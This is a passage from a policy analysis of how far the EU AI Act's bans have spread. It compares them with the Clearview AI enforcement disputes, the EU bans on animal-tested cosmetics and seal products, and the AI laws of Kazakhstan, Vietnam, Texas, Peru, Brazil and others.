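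Some Europeans have therefore tried to put pressure on the people who run the company. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it was investigating whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers with Austrian prosecutors. A conviction could make travel to Europe risky for the managers, but the complaint only asks prosecutors to act.

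### The argument over jurisdiction

Clearview has fought the British fine in court, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*. In 2023 a tribunal found that the UK's Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction over the company. A higher tribunal partly reversed that decision in October 2025, and Clearview appealed. The Court of Appeal began a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026.

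The UK kept the GDPR's rules on territorial scope when it left the EU, so the case matters beyond Britain. Crane (2026) points out in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* that it raises questions about both the EU and the UK versions of the GDPR. A British judgment will not bind EU courts, but they will have to apply the same wording if a similar case reaches them.

The GDPR covers a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Europe. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone's behaviour (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It could argue that it only supplies search results, and that the police who ask for them do any monitoring. The counterargument is that a search can reveal where someone has been and with whom, and that Clearview collects and sorts the faces so that its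 customers can find this out.

Clearview also argues that the law does not cover its work for foreign governments. Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the Commissioner, responds that only governments can claim such protection. Rijo reports the group as saying that Clearview would lose the whole appeal if the judges decided that the company itself monitors people, because the argument about foreign governments concerns only monitoring by its customers.

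A serious argument for Clearview's position is that if a country can regulate any company that collects pictures of its residents, a search engine could face orders from almost every government, including some that want to suppress criticism. The GDPR's defenders can reply that a face code is much more sensitive than an ordinary web link, and that people have no other practical way to control its use. Even if the Commissioner wins this argument, Clearview has no known assets in Britain from which to collect the fine.

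### Why the scraping ban adds little

Clearview's method is the kind of untargeted face scraping that Article 5 bans, but the ban probably does not apply to the company's current business. The AI Act does not cover an American company that scrapes European photographs and sells the results only to American police, because the company does not supply a system in the EU and nobody uses its output there.

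The GDPR can still cover a company like Clearview AI if it monitors Europeans. The new ban carries a higher maximum fine than the GDPR, but that makes little difference to a company that does not pay. The ban is more likely to deter a competitor that wants to set up or sell in Europe.

Clearview still sells to American law enforcement. Its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that US police had run nearly a million searches. In July 2026 Tim Cushing of the technology blog Techdirt listed Clearview among the surveillance companies that the US immigration agency ICE pays.

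### Why Google complied and Clearview did not

Google has offices, staff and a large advertising business in Europe, so regulators can collect a fine and the company has revenue to protect. The GDPR also let Google keep its main products as long as it changed how it obtained consent and handled data. Clearview had no European revenue to protect, and regulators wanted it to delete part of its product.

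Clearview cannot easily tell which of its billions of faces belong to Europeans. In Bradford's theory, a company that cannot separate its markets follows the strictest rule everywhere. But this difficulty made compliance more damaging for Clearview, because it might have had to delete far more than European faces to be sure that it had complied. Burt reports the company's argument that a deletion order could end its business. Clearview had no European sales to offset that loss, so it stood to lose less by ignoring the order.

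In each European case, Clearview was absent from Europe and the orders were severe, so these cases don't establish which factor mattered more. Both factors were also present in Canada, where Clearview stopped serving customers in 2020, while regulators were investigating it, but then resisted their demand to delete Canadians' photographs.

Illinois has a strict law on biometric data, and American courts can enforce their judgments against Clearview. In 2022 the company settled a lawsuit there by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private businesses in the United States or, for five years, to any customer in Illinois, including the police. One state's law thus changed Clearview's conduct across the country when the orders of several European regulators had not. But Clearview could still sell to police in other states, so even a court with power over the company did not end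 its main activity.

American courts have not yet made Clearview compensate the people in its database on a large scale either. A separate settlement offered them a stake in the company instead of a fixed payment. According to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*, a federal appeals court has since vacated the deal, partly because its benefits were "meager".

Data protection law spread most easily where a government already wanted such a law, or wanted easier access to European data and had little to lose by agreeing. The American government is in a different position because it is one of Clearview's customers. The EU could perhaps have bargained with the adequacy decision it granted the United States in July 2023, after Italy, Greece and France had fined Clearview. The decision did not require Washington to stop buying from the company or to help collect the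 fines.

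## EU bans on animal-tested cosmetics and seal products

Unlike Clearview, cosmetics companies and fur traders had European customers to lose, and the EU used access to those customers to enforce two bans meant to protect animals. Both bans concern practices that often take place outside Europe, such as toxicity tests on rabbits in foreign laboratories and seal hunts off Newfoundland. Their effects abroad are easier to see than the AI Act's because they are much older.

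### From banning tests to banning products

In 1993 the EU scheduled a ban on animal-tested cosmetics to start in 1998. The start was postponed in 1997 and again in 2000 because non-animal methods were not ready, according to Understanding Animal Research's *Cosmetic testing*. The Commission could order those delays itself. In 2003 Parliament and the Council wrote a new three-stage timetable into law, which only new legislation could change.

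| Start date | What became illegal |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2004 | Testing finished cosmetics on animals in the EU |
| 11 March 2009 | Testing ingredients on animals in the EU, and selling cosmetics that rely on new animal tests, with three exceptions |
| 11 March 2013 | Selling cosmetics that rely on the three remaining kinds of test |

The three exceptions were tests for harm from repeated use, for harm to fertility or unborn children, and for how the body absorbs and eliminates a substance. These are the hardest tests to replace because they depend on how a whole body reacts over time. The European Commission (2011) acknowledged that non-animal versions were still lacking, but left open how to respond. In March 2013 the European Commission (2013) announced that it would not propose any changes, and the last stage took effect. Its press release, *Full EU ban on animal testing for cosmetics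 enters into force* (2013), cited many Europeans' firm belief that developing cosmetics does not justify animal tests.

Alternatives to animal testing were still incomplete in 2013, as they had been in 1997 and 2000, but this time delaying the ban would have required a new law. None was passed, so the ban took effect on the date already set in the legislation.

A ban on testing in the EU can push the tests to laboratories elsewhere, which doesn't help the animals. The marketing ban was meant to prevent this by excluding products based on how they were developed, anywhere in the world. Two identical shampoos can therefore have a different legal status in the EU if only one company used new animal tests to prove its shampoo safe. In principle, the EU could also exclude AI systems based on how they were developed.

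The Court of Justice left companies a way to split their products, so that they could follow this kind of rule in the EU without following it everywhere. The rule had seemed well suited to spreading abroad. A product has the same history wherever it is sold, so it looked as if a company would have to comply everywhere or leave the EU.

### Tests for foreign regulators

The case, C-592/14, began after three members of the European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients, a trade association, tested ingredients on animals outside the EU to sell cosmetics in China and Japan. The law there required such tests, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-592/14, European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients*. The federation asked the High Court in London whether companies could still sell products with these ingredients in Britain, then an EU member, and the High Court referred the question to the EU's Court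 of Justice.

The EU's Cosmetics Regulation bans the sale of products with ingredients tested on animals "in order to meet the requirements of this Regulation". On a literal reading, a test done for the Chinese authorities is not done to meet European requirements, so the ban would not apply. But a company could then run every test abroad, name a foreign law as the reason and use the results in Europe. The opposite reading, that any animal test makes an ingredient illegal, would have forced companies to choose between Europe and China.

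The Court took a position between the two in September 2016. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *EU law protects the EU market from cosmetic products containing ingredients* (2016), the EU may keep a product out if the company uses the results of animal tests to prove that the product is safe, wherever the tests took place. But foreign tests alone do not break the ban, so companies "don't necessarily have to choose between the EU and emerging markets", as HBW Insight's *Landmark EU Ruling* puts it.

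A company can therefore test a face cream on rabbits for a foreign regulator, prove its safety to European authorities with other data, and sell the same cream in both places. Producing two sets of evidence for one product costs much less than running a second production line. The ruling keeps companies from relying on animal tests to enter the European market, but products sold there may still have been tested on animals.

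The narrower rule is easier to enforce. Every cosmetic sold in the EU must have a safety assessment, and the company must keep a file that includes any animal tests done for foreign regulators. An inspector can check whether the assessment relies on those tests. It would be far harder to show that nobody anywhere had ever tested an ingredient on an animal.

### How China changed its rules

China used to require animal tests for all imported cosmetics before they could go on sale. A European brand that refused the tests could not sell in Chinese shops, although it could sell online to Chinese customers from abroad. Many large companies accepted the tests.

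In 2014 China stopped requiring animal tests for ordinary cosmetics made in China, such as shampoo and make-up. Foreign companies could benefit only by manufacturing there. In May 2021 China extended the exemption to ordinary imports, as long as the company provides a safety assessment and a certificate from its home authorities that it follows good manufacturing practice. China still requires animal tests for some products, including "special" cosmetics such as hair dyes and sunscreens, and many products with new ingredients.

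The EU ban probably contributed to this change, because it created demand for non-animal methods and gave European exporters a reason to lobby for their acceptance. But China exempted domestically made products first, which suggests that helping its own manufacturers mattered too. It did not exempt imports until eight years after the EU's full marketing ban, and by then the Court's ruling had made it easier for companies to serve both markets.

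### Counting the countries that followed

In March 2023, on the tenth anniversary of the EU's full ban, the campaign group Humane Society International counted 43 countries with bans. It raised the figure to 45 when Chile passed its law. ChemLinked's *Advancements in Global Animal Testing Regulations*, updated in April 2026, gives a total of around 40 countries and regions.

These totals make the EU's influence look greater than it was, because they appear to count each of its 27 members. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have to apply EU cosmetics law as members of the European Economic Area, and the United Kingdom kept the ban when it left the EU. Subtracting these 31 countries from a total of 45 leaves about 14 that chose to adopt a ban. The table lists most of the best-known ones.

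| Country or territory | Date | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | In force January 2013 | No import or sale of animal-tested cosmetics |
| India | In force 2014 | No testing or import |
| New Zealand | In force 2015 | No testing in the country |
| South Korea | In force 2017 | No sale, with several exceptions |
| Taiwan | In force 2019 | No testing in the territory |
| Australia | In force 2020 | No new animal data for ingredients used only in cosmetics |
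| Mexico | Adopted 2021 | No testing or sale |
| Canada | In force December 2023 | No testing, and no sale based on new animal data |
| Chile | Adopted 2024 | No testing or sale |
| Brazil | Adopted 2025 | No testing, and no new animal data as proof of safety |

Israel's ban on importing and selling animal-tested cosmetics started ten weeks before the last stage of the EU's ban, but Israel may still have been following the EU, which had published its timetable a decade earlier. HBW Insight's *Cosmetic Animal-Testing Regs Tighten Around Globe, Per EU’s Example* treats Israel as part of a trend that Europe began. Britain more clearly acted for its own reasons. It stopped licensing animal tests for cosmetics in 1998, years before the EU's bans, and may have influenced them.

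Canada probably borrowed its approach from the EU. Canada's law, like the Court's 2016 ruling, mainly concerns whether a company relies on animal data to prove safety. California's law, in force since 2020, has the same focus and allows tests for foreign regulators as long as the company does not use the results to support sales in California. The EU had already tested this compromise in court, though Canada and California could have arrived at it independently.

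Campaigners did much to spread the bans. Humane Society International says that it and its partners helped secure laws in Brazil, Mexico, Canada, India, South Korea and Australia. It has an interest in claiming credit, but it did run campaigns in these countries. According to Cruelty Free International's *We call for strengthening of Cosmetic Products Regulation*, the EU bans served as the benchmark for laws elsewhere. Campaigners could point to a large market where the cosmetics industry had survived a ban, which is a better argument to legislators than a forecast that it would. Nobody can say how many of these laws would have passed without the EU's example.

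Some of the laws also changed very little. New Zealand banned a practice that was not taking place there. HBW Insight's *‘Legislation In Search Of A Problem’* reports the industry's view that companies no longer tested finished cosmetics on animals, although this view does not cover tests on ingredients. The United States still has no federal ban. EARA, an association that supports biomedical research with animals, also notes in *Cosmetic testing bans outside Europe* that Japan does not classify several of the EU's cosmetics the same way, so a company selling them in Japan may face drug rules with their own testing requirements.

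### Animal tests under chemicals law

The EU still orders animal tests on some cosmetic ingredients because its general chemicals law, REACH, requires manufacturers to show that their substances are safe for factory workers and the environment as well as consumers. Personal Care Insights' *PETA US tightens cruelty-free list to close EU animal testing loophole* describes the resulting conflict with the Cosmetics Regulation.

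The German manufacturer Symrise took this conflict to court after the European Chemicals Agency told it to test two sunscreen ingredients on animals. Symrise used both only in cosmetics and argued that the cosmetics bans ruled out the tests. The EU's General Court rejected the argument in November 2023 because the bans cover tests done to meet the Cosmetics Regulation and do not cancel duties under REACH. The wording that lets companies test on animals for foreign regulators therefore also lets the EU require such tests under its own chemicals law.

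More than 1.2 million people signed a European citizens' initiative asking the EU to protect and strengthen the cosmetics ban. The Commission promised a plan to replace animal tests for chemicals but did not propose changing the Cosmetics Regulation. In response, the campaign group PETA US now considers where companies sell when certifying them as cruelty-free, so selling in the EU, once the model for these bans, can count against a company.

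### The 2009 ban on seal products

Seal products include fur coats, boots and capsules of omega-3 oil. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023) traces the EU's restrictions to 1983, when it banned imports of products from harp and hooded seal pups for two years, a ban it later made permanent. Several member states then also restricted products from adult seals, but others did not. These differences obstructed trade within the EU, which gave the EU the legal basis for a general ban in 2009.

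The 2009 regulation banned the sale of seal products from any country, including EU members. It had three exceptions:

- products from traditional hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities that contribute to their subsistence;
- products from hunts meant only to manage marine resources, for example to protect fish stocks;
- goods that travellers bring in for themselves or their families.

Like most of Article 5 of the AI Act, the ban on seal products applies to placing products on the EU market but not to some other business activities. For example, between 2019 and 2022 a company in Estonia legally imported about 8,000 tanned sealskins from Canada and Norway, made shoes from them and exported all the shoes.

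### The public morals defence

Canada and Norway challenged the seal ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules limit members' freedom to block imports. Article XX(a) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade makes an exception for measures "necessary to protect public morals". According to Thomas (2023), in *The Trade in Seal Products and the WTO*, the Commission had thought around the turn of the century that animal welfare did not qualify. Part of the worry was that a ban on cruelly produced goods would impose European values on other countries. Campaigners answered that it would protect Europeans' own moral sensibilities by keeping such goods out of their shops.

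The WTO's Appellate Body accepted essentially that answer in May 2014. Canada had argued that the EU could not claim a moral objection to seal hunting while it tolerated suffering in slaughterhouses and other kinds of hunting. The judges rejected this argument, and the American Society of International Law's *Sealing the Deal* approves of their decision because no government treats all comparable moral problems alike. A WTO member can therefore ban one cruel practice without banning all the others. The judges left open whether a country may use the exception for a measure that concerns only conduct abroad, with no link to what its own people consume.

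The EU still lost part of the case because a measure that qualifies under Article XX must also avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination. Almost all seal products from Greenland could use the Inuit exception, while most from Canada and Norway could not. The judges did not treat this difference as decisive by itself. They objected that the EU had made no effort to improve animal welfare in indigenous hunts, that its vague criteria might let in products from commercial hunts, and that it could have done more to help Canadian Inuit use the exception. The marine resources exception also favoured EU products, according to the WTO's short summary of the dispute, *EC* (2021).

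In 2015 the EU corrected the regulation but kept the ban. It deleted the marine resources exception and made animal welfare a condition of the Inuit exception. The Commission also recognised the governments of Nunavut and the Northwest Territories, in northern Canada, as bodies that can certify Inuit products. These changes did not benefit Canada's commercial sealers, who had the most to gain from the case.

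### Did the ban reduce hunting?

Canada had been the world's largest exporter of seal products. In the table, the number of harp seals killed comes from Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Statistics on the seal harvest*, and the value of the pelts and meat that hunters landed comes from *Canada's Seal Harvest* (Lafrance, 2017), a paper for the Canadian parliament.

| Year | Harp seals killed | Landed value (millions of Canadian dollars) |
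|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 366,000 | 14.9 |
| 2006 | 355,000 | 30.1 |
| 2008 | 218,000 | 6.8 |
| 2009 | 77,000 | 0.8 |
| 2011 | 38,000 | 0.7 |
| 2013 | 98,000 | 2.6 |
| 2015 | 35,000 | 1.1 |

The hunt never recovered, and in 2024 hunters took 31,000 harp seals. Exports also fell, from 18 million Canadian dollars in 2006 to 515,000 in 2022, according to The Canadian Press' *As Europe reviews its rules on seal products, Canada calls for easing* (2024). Canada's fisheries minister blamed EU regulations.

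The timing does not fit that explanation well. The landed value had already fallen by 77% between 2006 and 2008, though much of this was a return to normal, because a pelt fetched an exceptional $100 in 2006 and averaged $27 afterwards. Hunting then collapsed in the spring of 2009, before the EU adopted the regulation that September and began to apply the sales ban in August 2010. Parliament voted for the ban in May 2009, so buyers may have held back in anticipation. But there was also a global recession, and Lafrance reports that fur prices and demand for luxury goods both fell.

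The EU bought too little for the loss of direct sales there to explain most of the fall in Canada's seal exports. It was Canada's largest customer in 2006, but bought only $5.4 million worth, according to a committee of the House of Commons of Canada. That was about 30% of the total. Other countries closed their markets too. The United States had restricted seal imports since 1972, and Russia, an important buyer of pelts, banned harp seal skins in 2011. Switzerland also has a ban, according to Wat's *Seal hunt advocate claims vindication, as Senate committee urges help for industry*. Taiwan admits seal oil only with proof of an indigenous hunt (Global Affairs Canada, 2023), a condition much like the EU's.

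There is better evidence that the ban helped keep the hunt small. Canada allowed hunters to take 400,000 harp seals in 2016, but they landed 66,800, so a lack of buyers probably limited them more than the quota did. China was the largest market for Canadian pelts in 2015 but imported just 686. Very little of the pelt trade seems to have found new customers, which matters because a common objection to regional bans is leakage, where the banned activity moves elsewhere instead of stopping. The EU probably deserves some of the credit, along with the other bans, the fall in fur prices and decades of campaigning.

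The ban also hurt Inuit producers, whom the EU had meant to spare. Greenland is allowed to sell its sealskins in Europe, but sales to its main tannery remain far below their level before the ban. Between 2019 and 2022, Nunavut certified a handful of skins and skulls for export to the EU, and the Northwest Territories certified two coats. Both governments told the Commission that Inuit producers feared breaking EU rules and that European buyers had lost interest, often because they thought all seal products were illegal. A ban can thus change behaviour it does not prohibit by making a product disreputable, even when legislators do not want this effect.

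### Substitutes, records and public support

Neither ban required European consumers to give up much. Cosmetics companies could keep using thousands of existing ingredients and rely on animal tests done before the deadlines. Shoppers could replace sealskin with other leather and seal oil with fish oil. The bans worked less well where people had no good substitute. Regulators still lack accepted non-animal methods for some of the effects that REACH covers, so they order animal tests. Many Inuit communities had few sources of cash besides sealing. The Senate of Canada's *Sealing the Future* records that Steven Lonsdale of the Qikiqtani Inuit Association told a Senate committee that international bans on seal products had been "devastating".

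Cosmetics regulators also had records to inspect, because companies have to show their data to prove a product safe. A sealskin carries no evidence of how the animal died. The EU argued at the WTO that it had banned nearly all seal products, instead of only those from cruel hunts, because nobody could effectively monitor whether hunters killed each seal humanely. It therefore had to define the exceptions by who hunted the seal and why. Those exceptions led to the discrimination that the WTO objected to and the paperwork that Nunavut now considers an undue burden.

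Even good records would not have helped with hunts that never depended on sales. Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Sweden reported killing about 10,300 seals between 2019 and 2022, mainly to protect fisheries. The hunters are not allowed to sell the skins, so they often destroy or dump what they cannot use themselves. FACE, the European hunters' federation, calls this a "policy paradox" in *European Parliament supports wildlife management principles* (2026). Sweden thinks the ban makes hunting less attractive, so it may save some seals, but it does little to deter people who kill seals to protect their nets.

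Public support for both bans has been broad. In a 2024 survey in 13 member states, 80% of respondents backed the ban on products from commercial seal hunts, according to Humane World for Animals' *REFIT EU Regulation on Trade in Seal Products* (2025). Humane Society International's *Public demands animal testing bans* cites a 2013 Australian survey in which 85% opposed animal testing for cosmetics. Campaigners chose which surveys to publicise, but the majorities are large. In the seal case, this support also mattered legally, because the public morals defence requires a genuine moral concern among the public.

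Support for the seal ban is weakest where it harms people's interests. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Sweden want the EU to lift the ban or restore the marine resources exception. The Commission began reviewing the seal rules in May 2024 and had not published its findings by November 2025. That month, animal welfare groups warned that the Commission might again allow sales from small hunts. They pointed out that the EU had removed this exception to comply with the WTO ruling.

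## Which countries have copied the AI Act's bans

The AI Act's bans, set out in Article 5, have applied only since February 2025, but a few legislatures have already followed them. Kazakhstan has enacted a list that closely resembles the EU's, while Vietnam, Peru and Texas have adopted some of the bans. Brazil's Senate has passed a bill with most of the original bans, but it isn't law yet. South Korea and Japan have AI laws, but these don't ban any of the practices on the EU's list.

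A law that sorts AI systems by risk may not ban any of them, although commentators often treat countries with such laws as followers of the AI Act. South Korea's law borrows the EU's language of risk and transparency, as Anda Bologa of CEPA points out, but contains no outright bans. The table therefore covers only bans that resemble those in Article 5. It leaves out Norway, which is writing the whole AI Act into its own law, because members of the European Economic Area have to adopt most EU market rules.

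| Jurisdiction | Bans that resemble Article 5 | In force? | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Manipulation, exploiting vulnerability, social scoring, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition | Since January 2026 | No separate fine for the bans; 865,000 tenge (about €1,500) for repeated harm caused with AI |
| Vietnam | Manipulation, exploiting vulnerability | Since March 2026 | Fines or prosecution; the AI law sets no amounts |
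| Texas | Manipulation, social scoring and some biometric identification by public bodies, sexual deepfakes, child sexual abuse material | Since January 2026 | $200,000 per violation |
| Peru | Manipulation, some surveillance | Since early 2026 | No fines of its own |
| Brazil | Manipulation, exploiting vulnerability, social scoring by public bodies, predicting crime, live identification in public, child sexual abuse material | No, still a bill | 50 million reais or 2% of revenue |
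| South Korea | None | AI law in force since January 2026 | 30 million won (about €21,000) for other breaches |
| Japan | None | AI law in force since 2025 | None |
| Canada | None | No, the bill lapsed in January 2025 | None |

### Kazakhstan and Vietnam

Kazakhstan's 2025 law *On Artificial Intelligence* bans the "creation and operation" of AI systems with any of seven functions. It took effect on 18 January 2026, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advances Human-Centered AI With New Law, Governance Program, and UNESCO Assessment*. Five of the functions correspond to bans in Article 5 of the AI Act. The other two, handling personal data unlawfully and producing output that other laws forbid, add little because both were already illegal.

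Some of the Kazakh bans look stricter than the originals. Kazakhstan bans manipulation that creates a threat of harm, while the EU bans it only if significant harm is at least reasonably likely. Kazakhstan also bans emotion recognition everywhere, including at borders, where the EU allows it. But that ban doesn't apply if the person consents, and other Kazakh laws can make exceptions to it and to the ban on social scoring. The government could therefore score its citizens by passing a law that permits it. The ban on biometric categorisation covers only systems used to discriminate.

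Vietnam's list is shorter. VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a translation on the government's news portal, forbids developing, providing or using AI for four purposes. One is to deceive or manipulate people with fabricated or simulated people and events, if this is intentional and systematic and causes serious harm. Another is to exploit vulnerable groups, including ethnic minorities as well as children, elderly people and people with disabilities. The other two are to break existing laws and to create false content that could seriously harm national security or public order. A separate clause, which has no equivalent in Article 5, forbids obstructing or disabling the human oversight that the law requires.

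Neither Vietnam nor Kazakhstan copied the EU's bans on live facial recognition by police, on predicting crime from profiles or on scraping images of faces. Vietnam also left out the bans on social scoring and emotion recognition. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung expected China to copy European rules for companies but not limits on the state, which is largely what Vietnam and Kazakhstan have done. But the two researchers thought liberal democracies were the most likely to copy the bans, and neither country is one.

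### Texas, Peru and Brazil

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It also bans public bodies from giving people social scores, in wording close to the EU's, and restricts how they use biometric data to identify people. A December 2024 draft was closer to Article 5 and would also have banned systems that infer emotions without consent. Siegmann and Anderljung thought American states were much more likely than Congress to follow the EU, and so far they have been right.

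Peru is the exception in Bologa's otherwise pessimistic survey for CEPA. It has two AI laws that take a similar approach to the EU's, and another 17 bills. In September 2025, the government issued detailed rules that prohibit some uses of AI, including manipulating people's decisions and mass surveillance without a legal basis. Analysts cited by Bologa warn that Peru lacks the oversight to keep its promises.

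Brazil's Senate approved Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024. The bill would ban practices that pose an "excessive risk", and its list goes beyond Article 5 in places. It includes autonomous weapons, which the AI Act exempts along with other military systems. It also includes systems that enable the production of child sexual abuse material, which the EU did not add to its list until 2026. Fines could reach 50 million reais or 2% of annual revenue, according to FairNow's *What is Brazil AI Bill 2338/2023?*, and the bans would apply 180 days after the bill becomes law.

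The bill has moved slowly since then. Demarest's *Artificial intelligence reignites debates in the Brazilian House of Representatives* (2026) reported in March that the lower house was still considering it and had just received two more AI bills. One obstacle is that Brazil's constitution allows only the executive to propose new administrative bodies, so the government had to submit a second bill in December 2025 to create the system of regulators, as Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil’s AI Act* explains. The main bill must return to the Senate if the lower house changes it significantly.

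### Laws without bans

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, after the EU had adopted the bans in Article 5, but its legislators chose not to copy them. Developers of "high-impact" systems submit a risk review to a ministry, and officials mostly act after a product is on the market. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the law's first year. Japan's 2025 law relies on voluntary cooperation and has neither bans nor fines.

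The legal scholar Marco Almada argues that both countries focused on innovation and avoided the AI Act's stricter requirements. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, notes that commentators still sometimes describe the two laws as influenced by the EU. Any such influence did not extend to the bans in Article 5.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, although CEPA treats it as still under discussion and names Canada and Brazil as the two major economies closest to the EU's model. The bill had no list of prohibited practices like Article 5, but it would have created a few criminal offences, such as knowingly making available an AI system likely to cause serious harm.

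### Broader bans with smaller penalties

Kazakhstan, Vietnam, Texas and the Brazilian bill all prohibit developing at least some of the systems they ban. In that respect they go further than the AI Act, because most of Article 5 prohibits only selling, supplying or using such systems. A company in Almaty may not build a social scoring system even if it plans to sell it only abroad, whereas the AI Act does not appear to stop a company in Berlin from doing so.

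The penalties are much weaker than the AI Act's, except in the Brazilian bill. Ulitin's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence* describes two new offences, failing to disclose AI-generated content and causing harm with AI. Neither specifically covers the banned functions. A large company that repeatedly causes harm faces a fine of 865,000 tenge. Kazakh law does require owners to act immediately if a banned function appears, and shut the system down if necessary.

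Vietnam's AI law leaves the government to set fines. A decree of November 2026 allows fines of up to 200 million dong (roughly €6,500) for organisations in the digital technology industry, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). But the decree enforces an older law, and the AI law had removed that law's provisions on AI, so the decree may not cover the AI bans. Vietnamese authorities can also suspend a system or order its recall after a serious incident, which a company that wants to stay in the country would probably fear more than the fine.

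### Copying or coincidence

Shared wording is good evidence of copying if the phrase is unusual, but two countries may have taken an ordinary phrase from the same third source. Citations in legislative records show which sources the drafters had. The order of events can rule out copying, as it does for Brazil's ban on systems that produce child abuse material. Trade with the EU can give a legislature a motive to copy, but it cannot show that the legislature acted on that motive.

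Kazakhstan's law easily passes the wording test, because its ban on social scoring closely matches the EU's. Both cover scoring of individuals or groups "over a certain period of time", based on their social behaviour or on certain personal characteristics. The EU's text describes these characteristics as "known, inferred or predicted", and the English translation of the Kazakh law has "known, assumed or predicted". Two legislatures are unlikely to have arrived at this wording independently. The Kazakh drafters probably worked from a later version than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which said only "known or predicted" and didn't cover the scoring of groups. The timing also fits, because Kazakhstan's president signed the law in November 2025, nearly a year and a half after the EU adopted the AI Act.

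Kazakhstan's drafters more likely copied the EU's list because it was a convenient, ready-made text than because of trade. The EU is Kazakhstan's largest trading partner, but it mainly buys oil, and copying Article 5 doesn't give a country easier access to the European market.

The evidence for Vietnam is more mixed. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* finds that Vietnam's law took many of its concepts from the AI Act. The definitions support this. As in the AI Act, a provider is whoever releases a system under its own name or trademark, even if someone else built it, and people who use AI for personal purposes do not count as deployers. The definition of an AI system is also nearly identical, but this is weak evidence of copying because the EU took much of its own definition from the OECD.

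Vietnam's drafters also worked fast, which makes borrowing more likely. According to Baker McKenzie, the government assigned the law to a ministry in late August 2025, and the ministry published a draft about a month later. The National Assembly passed the law on 10 December. VietNamNet reported that the highest of the draft's four risk levels was "unacceptable", the EU's term for practices it bans.

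The final law has only three levels, but legislators kept the content of the fourth by moving it into an article on prohibited acts, a standard part of Vietnamese laws. Vietnam seems to have borrowed the EU's framework and then written most of the bans itself. Its manipulation ban is worded quite differently from the EU's, and its ban on false content that threatens public order comes from Vietnam's own political priorities. Trade would have given Vietnam little reason to follow Europe, since the country exports far more to the United States, whose government opposes EU digital rules.

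### Why the Act as a whole has few followers

Nobody has yet measured how far Article 5 has spread. Bologa compared AI laws and bills in about a dozen countries, mostly on their general approach, and did not discuss Kazakhstan or Vietnam. Almada described how laws spread and what obstacles they meet, but left the testing to later research.

Bologa gives several reasons for the lack of imitators. The AI Act combines product testing, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one complicated law, and the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo calls the result a "patchwork effect". The Act also requires expensive checks before a product goes on sale, whereas Britain and Japan let companies release products first and monitor them afterwards. Many governments also see more benefits than dangers in AI.

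Almada also distinguishes friction from resistance. Friction makes copying difficult even for a willing government, for example if it lacks the experts to apply the rules on high-risk systems. Resistance is deliberate, as when companies lobby against the rules or a government wants its own law to protect its digital sovereignty.

Most of these reasons apply much more to the rules on high-risk systems than to the bans. A list of bans is short and can take effect without auditors or technical standards. Kazakhstan adopted the list but left out most of the rest of the Act. It defines high-risk systems mainly by the damage their failure could cause, and lets owners classify their own systems. South Korea instead adopted the idea of regulating important uses, without banning any.

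### What may be lost in copying

Almada and the legal scholar Anca Radu have argued that the AI Act could harm human rights by spreading abroad, an outcome they call a Brussels side effect. They point out that the EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it wrote the AI Act largely as a product safety law. Such laws work best for dangers that engineers can estimate from the likelihood and severity of an accident, and less well for harms such as discrimination or the gradual loss of privacy, which are hard to express as numbers or technical requirements.

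Most national parliaments don't face these limits and could protect rights directly. If they copy the AI Act to save time, they inherit the weaknesses of a law the EU shaped around its own treaties. As Crum summarises the argument, the AI Act could become a global standard and still spread an approach that fails to protect fundamental rights.

The argument is persuasive for high-risk systems but applies less directly to the bans, because Article 5 forbids practices outright instead of asking companies to manage their risks. A copied ban can still protect people less than the original, because the EU's bans operate alongside independent courts, data protection authorities and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which a country does not get by copying the text. Kazakhstan's open-ended exceptions leave much to whoever writes its other laws, and Vietnam's ban on false content could be used against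 critics of the government as well as fraudsters. Counting countries with similar bans would mean treating all of these laws as successes.

### Pressure from the United States

In February 2025 Donald Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines and regulations burden American companies. That December the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. These measures were mainly about online speech, competition and taxes, so other governments can infer little from them about how the United States would respond if they copied Article 5.

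The pressure has had a clearer effect in Brussels. Crum reports that it and similar demands from European companies and politicians helped lead the Commission to consider pausing parts of the AI Act. Countries that gave up a ban because of the pressure are harder to find. Kazakhstan and Vietnam both passed their laws about nine months after Trump's memorandum, Vietnam while it was negotiating with Washington over tariffs.

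In the United States, Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a master's thesis by Gmeiner (2026), argues that Congress would also face serious First Amendment problems if it enacted several of the AI Act's main duties, because American law protects speech from government interference more strictly than EU law does. Companies can adopt European rules voluntarily without this problem, since the First Amendment restricts only the government.

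A ban on manipulative AI is probably the part of Article 5 most exposed to a free-speech challenge, because a chatbot manipulates people through words. Limits on the government's own conduct are safer. The Texas law fits this pattern, since it restricts public bodies' use of social scoring and punishes manipulation only when it is intentional.

### The EU's own delay

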